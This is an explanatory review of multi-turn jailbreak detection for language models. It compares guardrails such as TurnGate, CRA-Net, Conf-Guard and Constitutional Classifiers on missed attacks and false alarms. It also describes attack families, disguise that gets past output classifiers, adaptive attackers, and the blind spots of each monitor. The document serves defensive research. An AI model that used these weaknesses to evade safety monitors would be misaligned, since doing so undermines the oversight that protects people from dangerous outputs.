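Early detection is of little use if a guardrail misses most attacks. Qwen3Guard detected jailbreaks earliest on average but caught only 36% of them, probably the most obvious ones. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 125 for Granite Guardian, because it doesn't reread the conversation each time.

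These figures imply that DeepContext caught about 174 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 28 (3.5%) of the harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, DeepContext would raise more than 40 false alarms for every attack it caught.

The test may also have been too easy. The jailbreaks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, so length was a clue. The harmless conversations came from collections of general chat, instructions and software function calls, and the researchers did not match them to the attacks by subject. A monitor could have done fairly well just by noticing dangerous topics.

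It is also unclear how much the hidden state contributed. DeepContext beat the same guardrails on single-turn requests from JailbreakBench, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the next best. Memory of earlier turns can't help with a single-turn request, so at least part of its advantage probably comes from its encoder or its training data.

#### Is more history better?

The language models in the DeepContext study did no better with the whole conversation than with its last five turns. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.42 with the full history and 0.51 with the shorter window, which fits the idea that harmless text dilutes the evidence.

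*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports the opposite for a different detector. When that detector scored all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest one, its false alarm rate fell from 51% to 22% and its rate of missed attacks fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test on only 82 harmless conversations, but even with so few, the fall in false alarms is unlikely to be chance. Whether more history helps seems to depend on the detector, so an operator would need to test both settings.

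### Would this answer complete something harmful?

The same questions can lead to a safe conversation or a dangerous one, depending on how much the model reveals. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation so far, the new message and the model's draft answer. It passes or blocks the answer before the user sees it.

TurnGate looks for the closure turn, the earliest turn at which delivering the draft answer would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. If TurnGate blocks at that turn, the user gets help with every earlier question but not the last information needed to cause harm. A later block is a miss, and an earlier one refuses an answer that wasn't yet dangerous. A harmless conversation has no closure turn, so any block is a false alarm.

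#### Building the dataset

Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset to train and test TurnGate. It starts from 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts about chemistry and cybersecurity. The two sets share technical vocabulary, so a monitor can't succeed just by spotting alarming words. An automated agent pursued the aim of each prompt through about 20 conversations, producing 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones.

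In the harmful conversations, a judge model assessed after each answer whether the user had enough information. The conversation ended at the first turn judged sufficient, and that turn became the label. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the label, and the researchers verified that the conversation up to the previous turn was still insufficient. They kept all conversations that shared a starting prompt in the same part of the dataset, so TurnGate was tested on aims it had not seen in training.

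*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) used human raters to label every turn of 2,177 attack conversations for malicious intent. The raters knew the attacker's aim from the start, so they may have seen malice in opening questions that would look innocent to anyone else. TurnGate's judge was also given the aim, but it assessed whether the information was sufficient, which depends less on hindsight.

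The closure turn is still an estimate. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can vary with the judge and what the attacker already knows. An expert might have enough information by the second answer in a conversation where a beginner would need to reach the fourth.

#### Training and results

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The researchers first trained it to pass or block individual turns. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for blocking at the closure turn and passing earlier turns, and penalized it for missing the closure turn, blocking a harmless conversation, or blocking too early. The penalty for blocking too early was smaller the closer the block came to the closure turn.

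The table compares TurnGate with several alternatives on the test conversations. The last three columns divide the attacks by outcome. Sequential Monitor is an earlier method that reads only the user's messages.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the closure turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
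| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.3% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Sequential Monitor with GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Intention Analysis with Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 82.3% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Intention Analysis with GPT-5.2 | 75.2% | 62.3% | 17.4% | 20.3% |
| Intention Analysis with GPT-OSS-120B | 2.3% | 4.5% | 63.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
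| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the attacks in time, while Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all of them. About half of TurnGate's successful blocks came early. Reinforcement learning cut the share of missed attacks by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points came from blocking early and only seven from blocking at the right turn.

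TurnGate also interrupted 16.6% of the harmless conversations. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. But if one in 1,000 conversations on subjects like these were an attack, TurnGate would interrupt about 200 harmless conversations for every attack it stopped.

Shen and colleagues say that training on whole-conversation labels did worse on every measure than training on labels for individual turns, but their figures show a trade-off. The whole-conversation version missed half as many attacks as TurnGate but interrupted more than twice as many harmless conversations. It also beat the simplest turn-level version on the study's summary score, 0.568 to 0.361. Turn labels seem to help a monitor wait for stronger evidence, but an operator who worried most about missed attacks might prefer the whole-conversation version.

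The comparison also covers only one operating point for each monitor. Sequential Monitor, for example, blocked whenever it estimated a probability of harm above 0.5. A different threshold might have narrowed TurnGate's lead.

#### Intention Analysis on harmless conversations

Intention Analysis, which states the user's purpose before judging it, did very badly with GPT-OSS-120B. It blocked 97.7% of harmless conversations and 95.5% of attacks, so its blocks did not distinguish attackers from harmless users.

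A benchmark containing only attacks would not have shown this. Shen and colleagues give full credit for a block at the closure turn and partial credit for an earlier one. For example, a block on turn 2 earns half credit when closure is on turn 4. On this measure, Intention Analysis with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.574 and TurnGate scored 0.602.

The underlying model can't fully explain the refusals of harmless conversations, because GPT-OSS-120B passed 80.9% of them when the researchers simply asked it whether each exchange was harmful. Intention Analysis passed many more harmless conversations with other models, but with those models it missed most attacks. The main table in TurnGate's *Experimental Evaluation* (2026), the project's results page, lists only the GPT-OSS-120B version, which gives the impression that the method always refuses nearly everyone.

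The test also used Intention Analysis as a classifier that could only pass or block. In the original method, the main model can give a safe, partial answer when the user's intent is in doubt.

#### When the attacker adapts

The results above come from recorded conversations. In a live test, an automated attacker could go back after a block and try another route. It succeeded against TurnGate on 26% of aims after one round of five attempts and on nearly 68% after five rounds. Against Intention Analysis, it succeeded on about 77% after five rounds.

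Much of this rise could come from the extra attempts alone, since an attacker with a 26% chance of success in each of five independent rounds would succeed at least once 78% of the time. TurnGate slows a persistent attacker more than the alternatives do, but it doesn't stop one. An operator could limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts after repeated blocks.

The attacker in this test also used the same general method that produced TurnGate's training conversations, so the result may not hold for attackers who use other methods.

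### How a test can flatter a monitor

A monitor can score well by detecting some accidental difference between the attacks and the other conversations. Length is the easiest one to miss.

In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar represented each conversation as a path, with one point for the meaning of each message. All 7,525 conversations were attacks, and simple classifiers trained on the shape of these paths predicted which ones would succeed with an AUROC of 0.991. Failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns, whereas successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average, so counting turns was nearly enough to predict the outcome. Removing the turn count from the data made almost no difference, because the total length of the path contained the same information.

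The researchers then used only the first six turns of 2,926 longer conversations. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they converted each AUROC into d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations:

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The original AUROC gives a d′ of 3.35, and an AUROC of 0.70 gives a d′ of 0.74. The shape of the path therefore accounts for (0.74 / 3.35)², or about 5%, of the original d′², and length accounts for the other 95%. This is a rough estimate because it assumes normally distributed scores and compares two different sets of conversations.

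The remaining signal could still be useful, since it was present after only two turns, with an AUROC of 0.61. But the study included no harmless conversations, so it can't show whether a monitor would distinguish attackers from ordinary users. Llama Guard 4's near-chance scores in that study, which measured how well it predicted an attack's success, can't show this either.

This difference in labels is common. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label every attempted jailbreak as positive and others only the successful ones. Two monitors with the same score may therefore differ in whether they detect all attempts or only successful ones.

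Length is an even bigger problem in a version of CoSafe, a public collection of attack conversations. All 750 of its gradual attacks have three user turns, and all 1,050 of its other conversations have one. Counting turns separates the two groups perfectly, while GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of only 0.659 when it read the full text. Many of the one-turn conversations are direct attacks, so a monitor that correctly flagged them would score lower.

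#### Repeated wording

Mishra and colleagues avoided the length problem by giving every conversation eight user turns, but they built the conversations from 75 fixed templates. One user message appeared 200 times. A network could learn to recognise the repeated sentences without learning how risk builds up.

To test for this, they had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each template, rebuilt the dataset, and retrained and retested CRA-Net. Its AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829. At the threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, its false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 42.5%.

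Another version of CRA-Net, trained to rely less on features that reveal the type of attack, had an AUROC of 0.919 on both datasets. It was somewhat less accurate on the original templates but depended less on their exact wording.

Even the paraphrased conversations may be unrealistically easy to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini separated them perfectly when it read the whole text, which suggests that they contain obvious signs of harm that a careful attacker would leave out.

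#### Harmless conversations that are too tidy

The choice of harmless test conversations matters just as much. Sheta and colleagues first tested GradSafe, the detector that looks for a typical pattern of parameter changes, with 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were polished exchanges on subjects such as cooking and travel, and most had only two turns. With a window of three user messages, GradSafe's AUROC was 0.98.

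The monitor's score was only 0.76 when the attacks were compared with real WildChat conversations of about the same length. Real users had asked about sensitive subjects, changed topics and written emotionally. A threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations wrongly flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

Failed test runs can also raise a score. In the same study, 51 of 200 automated attacks crashed, leaving only the original, openly harmful request and no conversation. Counting these as multi-turn attacks would have raised GradSafe's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.59. The researchers left them out of their main results.

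### Unfamiliar attacks

Detecting a new kind of attack is harder than detecting new examples of a familiar one. Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on four kinds of attack and tested it on a fifth (a leave-one-family-out test). The table compares CRA-Net's AUROC on each kind of attack with and without that kind in the training data.

| Kind of attack | Included in training | Left out of training |
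|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Wearing down the model's refusals | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collecting details about a person | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Establishing a persona for the model | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Surrounding a request with unrelated text | 0.97 | 0.64 |

CRA-Net detected the wearing down of refusals without having trained on it, probably because the compliance signal measures it directly. On two other kinds of attack it did worse than guessing, usually rating the attacks as safer than the harmless conversations. Splitting a request into parts is the standard example of a gradual attack, so the score of 0.34 on these attacks is a serious weakness.

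Training on more kinds of attack helped. The average AUROC on the kind left out of training was 0.63 here, compared with 0.38 in an earlier test with only two kinds of attack in the training data. The researchers describe CRA-Net as a monitor for the kinds of attack covered in its training and don't claim that it works on others.

TurnGate handled a change of subject better, but its performance still dropped a lot when Shen and colleagues trained it on one of their two subjects and tested it on the other.

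| Test subject | Training subject | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 97.4% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 41.2% | 73.9% |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 92.9% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 50.3% | 86.3% |

The share of missed attacks more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other, though they call the decline moderate. Monitors trained on a single subject also let through a larger share of harmless conversations on that subject than the combined TurnGate did overall (83.4%). An operator who knows which subjects matter most might do better with a separate monitor for each.

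In live tests on other collections of harmful requests, TurnGate lowered the attack success rate in 10 of 12 categories. It made no difference in the other two, including malware and hacking, even though half its training conversations were about cybersecurity. TurnGate also reduced the success of a different automated attacker, but by less.

GradSafe did not generalize across attacks. It detected successful Crescendo attacks no better than chance, even though Crescendo was not designed to evade it.

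#### Good ranking, wrong threshold

CRA-Net's most encouraging result comes from attacks written by people. Mishra and colleagues trained it only on synthetic conversations, then tested it on 750 three-turn attacks from CoSafe and 222 three-turn chats from ShareGPT, where its AUROC was 0.919. But at the threshold set on synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and falsely flagged 1.8% of the chats. Part of the AUROC may also reflect differences in style, because the attacks and chats came from different collections.

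On the same test, the smallest Qwen3Guard, an ordinary guard model, had an AUROC of 0.997, better than the purpose-built monitor. Another ordinary guard model, a small version of Llama Guard 3, fell from 0.996 on the synthetic conversations to 0.695. Yet a larger Qwen3Guard found only 36% of the jailbreaks in the DeepContext test and stopped 21% of the attacks in the TurnGate test. Some of the gap between Qwen3Guard's results comes from the metric, since AUROC, unlike these percentages, doesn't depend on a threshold. The rest probably comes from differences between the attacks, so a monitor's rank on one benchmark is weak evidence about how it will do on another.

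Using real conversations to reset the threshold can reduce false alarms, as Mishra and colleagues found with the version of CRA-Net that withstood paraphrasing. At a threshold of 0.476, it flagged all 1,000 conversations they sampled from ShareGPT. At 0.492, it flagged none of them and still caught every attack in the synthetic test set. The researchers recommend 0.492 for deployment.

That recommendation is risky. All 1,000 ordinary conversations scored just below the threshold and within 0.016 of each other, so a slight shift in scores could make the monitor flag them all. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same conversations they used to measure false alarms. They report that the lower threshold caught 90% of attacks and the higher one caught 100%, which doesn't quite fit, because raising a threshold can't catch more of the same attacks. The 90% figure may be the target they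 set on other data. An operator would need to check the threshold on new conversations and attacks before relying on it.

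## Can a guardrail guarantee that it stops a chosen share of attacks?

A guardrail can guarantee this, but only on average and only for attacks like the ones its operator used to set the threshold. With *Conf-Guard*, an operator chooses a target, such as stopping 90% of attack conversations before the user sees a harmful answer, and calculates a threshold that meets it. The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless conversations the guardrail interrupts, and it can fail once attackers adapt.

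### Setting the threshold from recorded attacks

Conf-Guard adds a halting rule to an existing classifier. It scores the conversation at each turn and ends it the first time the score crosses a threshold. The main version checks each draft answer before the user sees it, so the answer that triggers the halt stays hidden.

To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of attack conversations in which someone has marked the first harmful answer. The simplest score is the classifier's probability that the latest answer is harmful. (Conf-Guard uses the negative logarithm of this probability, so its low scores are the suspicious ones, but the decisions are the same.) For each attack, the operator records the highest probability up to and including the first harmful answer. The guardrail stops the attack in time if this peak reaches the threshold. The threshold is the highest value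 that satisfies:

attacks stopped in time ≥ (n + 1) × γ

Here n is the number of attacks in the calibration set and γ is the target share. With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the right-hand side is 61 × 0.9, or 54.9, so the threshold must be low enough to stop at least 55 attacks. The operator sorts the 60 peaks from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the 55th. If that peak is 0.22, the guardrail halts any conversation in which an answer scores 0.22 or more.

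An attack that never gets a harmful answer counts as stopped even if the guardrail does nothing. The guarantee therefore covers the main model and the guardrail together.

High targets need many recorded attacks. With 60 attacks, a 99% target would require the threshold to stop at least 60.4 of them. That is impossible, so Conf-Guard would halt every conversation. A 99% target needs at least 99 attacks, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999.

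### Why the guarantee holds for any score

The guarantee assumes that the new attack and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled all 61 conversations, no one could tell which one was new. The new attack's peak is then equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking, so it has a 55/61, or 90.2%, chance of falling in the top 55. A threshold that stopped only 54 recorded attacks would give 88.5%, just short of the target.

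This assumption applies to whole conversations, not individual turns, so it can hold even if an attacker changes tactics between turns. It would hold, for example, if a developer hired testers at random from one pool to produce the recorded attacks, and later attackers came from the same pool.

Conf-Guard's guarantee does not require an accurate classifier. Even a guardrail that halted every conversation before the first answer would satisfy it. Conf-Guard uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a guarantee about error rates. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that such a guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, though the results are then useless. A guardrail with random scores would stop about 90% of attacks and about 90% of harmless conversations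 of the same length.

Coarse scores can also make a guardrail overshoot its target. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents the general framework behind Conf-Guard, shows that a system can exceed its target by a wide margin when a small change in the threshold changes many outcomes at once. For example, GPT-4.1 gave only yes-or-no verdicts in the Conf-Guard tests and missed 28.1% of one set of attacks. A threshold on those verdicts could stop either about 72% of the attacks or all of them, so meeting a 90% target would require halting every conversation.

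### One threshold can still miss its target

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. A real operator has only one, and if its attacks happen to be unusually easy to detect, the threshold will be too lenient. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of the true share for a single calibration set:

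true share ~ Beta(m, n − m + 1)

Here m is the number of recorded attacks that the threshold has to stop. For 55 out of 60 recorded attacks, the distribution is Beta(55, 6). The true share of attacks stopped has a 95% chance of being between about 82% and 96%, and a 44% chance of being below the 90% target. To be about 95% sure of stopping at least 90% of attacks, an operator would need a threshold that stops 58 of the 60. With 416 recorded attacks, the 95% range for a 90% target narrows to about 87% to 93%.

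### Guaranteeing one error rate leaves the other open

Conf-Guard sets its threshold using attacks alone, so the operator has to measure false refusals separately. An operator can instead use harmless messages to guarantee a false alarm rate, but this does not guarantee what share of attacks is detected.

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi applied conformal thresholds to five classifiers, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged 5–92% of reworded harmless prompts. Conformal thresholds narrowed the range of false-alarm rates to 11–23%, but detection of harmful requests fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

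The loss in detection can be much smaller. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for detecting phishing and spam that were meant to keep false alarms to 1%. With Claude Sonnet 4, the conformal threshold cut false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% and lowered detection of unwanted emails from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's detection fell much further, from 88.7% to 56.4%, because it gave only ten different scores and no cut-off came close to the 1% limit. Averaging three varied answers per email gave finer scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with false alarms still at about 0.5%.

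### How Conf-Guard performed

*Conf-Guard* tested seven classifiers on six datasets. Pairs of language models wrote the conversations in four of the datasets, using 13 published attack strategies. The other two combined messages from human attackers with harmless conversations from WildChat. Each source of attacks came in two versions, one with a model that behaved normally and one with a model instructed to comply. The compliant version shows the guardrail's own contribution more clearly. Language models also labelled the turns, and three people who checked a sample of the attacks agreed with 95.5% of the labels on average.

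The researchers improved the score by adding a measure of how unusual each answer is, based on its average distance from the five most similar answers in a collection of harmless conversations. They also tried separate thresholds for the two scores. If the guardrail halts only when both scores cross their thresholds, each threshold must be set to catch 95% of attacks to guarantee 90% overall, because the two could miss different attacks.

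The table gives attack success rates when the guardrail checked answers and halted 5% of harmless conversations. The last column shows the target that produced this false refusal rate.

| Attacks and target model | Best single classifier | Conf-Guard | Conf-Guard's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, compliant model | 56.2% | 47.2% | 44.5% |
| Human, normal model | 31.4% | 19.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemini, compliant model | 13.0% | 12.5% | 85.5% |
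| Gemini, normal model | 9.6% | 10.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT, compliant model | 3.8% | 3.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT, normal model | 5.8% | 3.8% | 95.0% |

Conf-Guard outperformed each individual classifier on five of the six datasets, but some of the leads are small. On human attacks against the compliant model, 42 of 89 attacks succeeded against Conf-Guard and 50 against the best classifier. Each rate has a margin of error of about 10.5 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The 5% false refusal rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only about four refusals in 89 harmless conversations.

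The target matters more to an operator than Conf-Guard's lead over other classifiers. The version in the table uses WildGuard as its classifier. On human attacks against the compliant model, it kept false refusals to 5% only with a target of 44.5%, far below the 90% in the earlier example. Allowing more false refusals helped, but Conf-Guard then had no advantage over WildGuard alone.

| Harmless conversations halted | Attack success with WildGuard alone | Attack success with Conf-Guard |
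|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| 5% | 62.9% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

Even with 15% of harmless conversations halted, nearly a fifth of the attacks succeeded. Guaranteeing that 90% of these attacks are stopped would therefore probably require halting more than 15% of harmless conversations. The normal model's figures are better partly because it resists many attacks itself. Only 51.2% of the human attacks succeeded against it without a guardrail, so a target of stopping 45% of them would require no halts.

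As with GradSafe, the much better results on synthetic data may be partly due to the harmless conversations, which language models wrote as tidy, simple requests for information. The human attacks have a different weakness, which is that the attackers' later messages don't respond to the answers they follow. The original collection contains only the attackers' messages, so Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new answers.

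The researchers report no violations of the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, apart from small dips that chance could explain. But with Qwen3Guard as the classifier and a target of 55%, the guardrail stopped only 42.7% of the human attacks on the compliant model. A gap of that size could arise by chance, depending on which attacks were used for calibration and which for testing, especially among so many combinations.

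### Did the conversation history help?

On all six datasets, the version of Conf-Guard in the first table scored each answer without using the earlier turns. Its guarantee still covers the whole conversation because the calibration uses each attack's highest score across turns.

The researchers tested the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the conversation history. The table gives attack success rates at a 5% false refusal rate. When the guard model checked messages, an attack counted as successful if the conversation continued past the first malicious message.

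| Attacks and target model | Checking answers: without history | Checking answers: with history | Checking messages: without history | Checking messages: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, compliant model | 68.5% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| Human, normal model | 40.7% | 37.2% | 79.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemini, compliant model | 47.6% | 73.1% | 59.1% | 86.5% |
| Gemini, normal model | 22.6% | 60.6% | 63.5% | 86.1% |
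| GPT, compliant model | 28.4% | 59.1% | 70.2% | 85.6% |
| GPT, normal model | 22.1% | 42.8% | 66.3% | 86.5% |

Conversation history raised the success rate of synthetic attacks by 15 to 38 percentage points in all eight comparisons, but made little difference for human attacks. Harmless early turns may have caused the increase by diluting the evidence of an attack, as they seemed to do for GradSafe on Llama, but the researchers did not test the cause.

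In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) found the opposite for a larger Llama Guard 3. Kim trained three guard models on either full conversations or short lists of the user's messages, then measured the share of attacks they detected. Llama Guard 3 detected 75.1% with full conversations and at most 24.5% with the lists. Qwen3Guard detected 54.9% with full conversations and 93.8% with one list format, but only 33.6% and 30.6% with two others. The list format could therefore matter more than the choice between full conversations and lists. These comparisons don't include false alarm rates, so a guard model may have detected more attacks by flagging more conversations.

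### When attackers adapt

Attackers can break exchangeability by learning from the guardrail's halts. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies the general problem of people who know how a model decides and change their inputs to suit their own interests. If 30% of new attacks used a method that always scores below the threshold, and the rest resembled the recorded ones, a guardrail calibrated to stop 90% would stop only 63% of new attacks.

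The guarantee also applies to one conversation at a time, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps starting new ones.

*Conf-Guard* tested the guarantee on unfamiliar attacks by calibrating the guardrail on ten of its 13 attack strategies and then running it on the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, including with Llama Prompt Guard 2 as the classifier. The test was fairly mild because the same language model wrote the attacks for both calibration and testing, and no attacker could learn from a halt because the conversations were already complete. A change of source can break a guarantee even without an adversary. Bista and colleagues set one classifier's threshold on legitimate emails from one collection, and it flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another, twice the intended limit.

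One alternative is to keep adjusting the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a method that becomes stricter after each error and slightly more lenient after each success. Its long-run error rate stays close to the target even if an adversary chooses the inputs. But a guardrail using this method would need feedback on which attacks it had missed, and operators may discover those late or never. Several attacks could also succeed in a row before the threshold adjusts enough, because the guarantee covers only the long-run average.

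Operators can also detect when attacks no longer resemble the recorded ones, and then recalibrate. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare a stream of attack prompts with each known source of attacks and raise an alarm only if no known source explains the recent prompts. Their main monitor, which uses the last 12 prompts, detected 45.8% of unfamiliar sources. A version that uses the whole stream detected 64.8%, but evidence from an earlier source can still affect it after the attacks change.

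After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. When added to an existing guardrail, either monitor caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But both monitors missed many new sources. They also need a stream of attack prompts, so an operator must first separate the attacks from ordinary traffic.

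## Does judging the answer work better than judging the user's intent?

Judging the answer probably works better for a few severe harms. An attacker can hide their intent, but a successful attack still has to produce an answer they can use, and a guardrail can look for that. This works less well when the model disguises the answer or the attacker collects it in harmless-looking pieces. Developers also still have to decide who may have the details.

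### Why an answer is harder to hide than a purpose

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered the one that read like an engineering calculation but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. A check on the answer would have treated the two alike, because both requests sought the same dangerous details.

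Judging the answer also avoids the problem that honest and malicious users can send identical messages. The developer doesn't need to decide which kind of user is asking, only whether a detail is too dangerous to give to everyone who asks for it. Withholding it does more good than harm when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the share of people asking who are malicious, H is the harm one of them could do with the detail, and B is the detail's value to an honest user. If one person in 1,000 is malicious, H has to be more than 999 times B. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen more infectious could easily meet that condition, but an explanation of how a common lock fails probably wouldn't. The approach therefore suits severe harms best, because for lesser ones the loss to honest users may exceed the harm the guardrail prevents.

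Some earlier results also favour checking answers. The original Llama Guard was better calibrated on two models' answers to jailbreak prompts than on the prompts themselves. In the Conf-Guard tests without conversation history, fewer attacks got past Llama Guard 3 when it checked answers than when it checked messages, though the two tests counted success differently.

### Why separate input and output checks failed

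Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what is allowed. The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

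*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. The input classifier, which didn't see the answer, could miss a harmful request that the attacker had scattered in pieces through a longer text. The output classifier could miss an answer in disguised language because it didn't receive the input that explained the disguise.

Disguise makes the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. It normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that used these methods. Someone who followed instructions obtained this way would risk serious errors. But the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

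### Reading the answer in context

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The classifier first checks the user's message alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens along with everything before it, and can stop the answer partway through. A phrase in the answer that looks harmless by itself may look suspicious when the classifier can also read the message that gave it another meaning.

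The researchers used their existing input classifier as the exchange classifier by giving it the answer as well, so it needed no special training. It was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the system cost 50% more to run.

To test the system, they paid people to find a single attack strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A strategy that obtained harmful answers to more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The table compares the old system with three new ones and lists costs relative to the old system's, which is set at 100.

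| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

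The exchange classifier halved the vulnerability rate, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally secure and the attempts were independent, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

The time testers needed is also encouraging. Four strategies got harmful answers to all eight questions from the old system, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one strategy did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

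#### A cheap check before an expensive one

The next version added a smaller exchange classifier that checks everything and passes suspicious cases to the larger one, as OpenAI's fast classifiers do. Its flags only trigger a second check, so the developer can set it to flag far more than a guardrail that blocks directly.

In this version, the first classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to the second. If the first costs 1 unit per exchange, the second adds an average of 0.3 units (0.1 × 3). The first classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the total cost, so making it cheaper saves the most money.

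The final system uses a probe as its first stage. The main model already produces many numbers as it writes, and the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

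Training the probe was harder than running it, because each training example had one label for the whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could treat the opening as harmless and raise its score later. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

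If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier reads it, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier worked better on recorded attacks than using either alone, probably because they tended to make different mistakes. As with other probes, an operator would need to recheck this one whenever the main model changed.

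#### What the final system achieved

Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 cases it received.

Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals, using the 0.38% from the original study as its baseline. The drop is about a third when measured against the old system's rate of 0.073% in the newer comparison. The final system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier did. Its clearest advantage is that it needs about 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

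The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all traffic, and the rate may be higher for chemists and biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is higher than the rate measured for the old system. The test shows that the final system is hard to break, but not that it is more secure than its predecessors.

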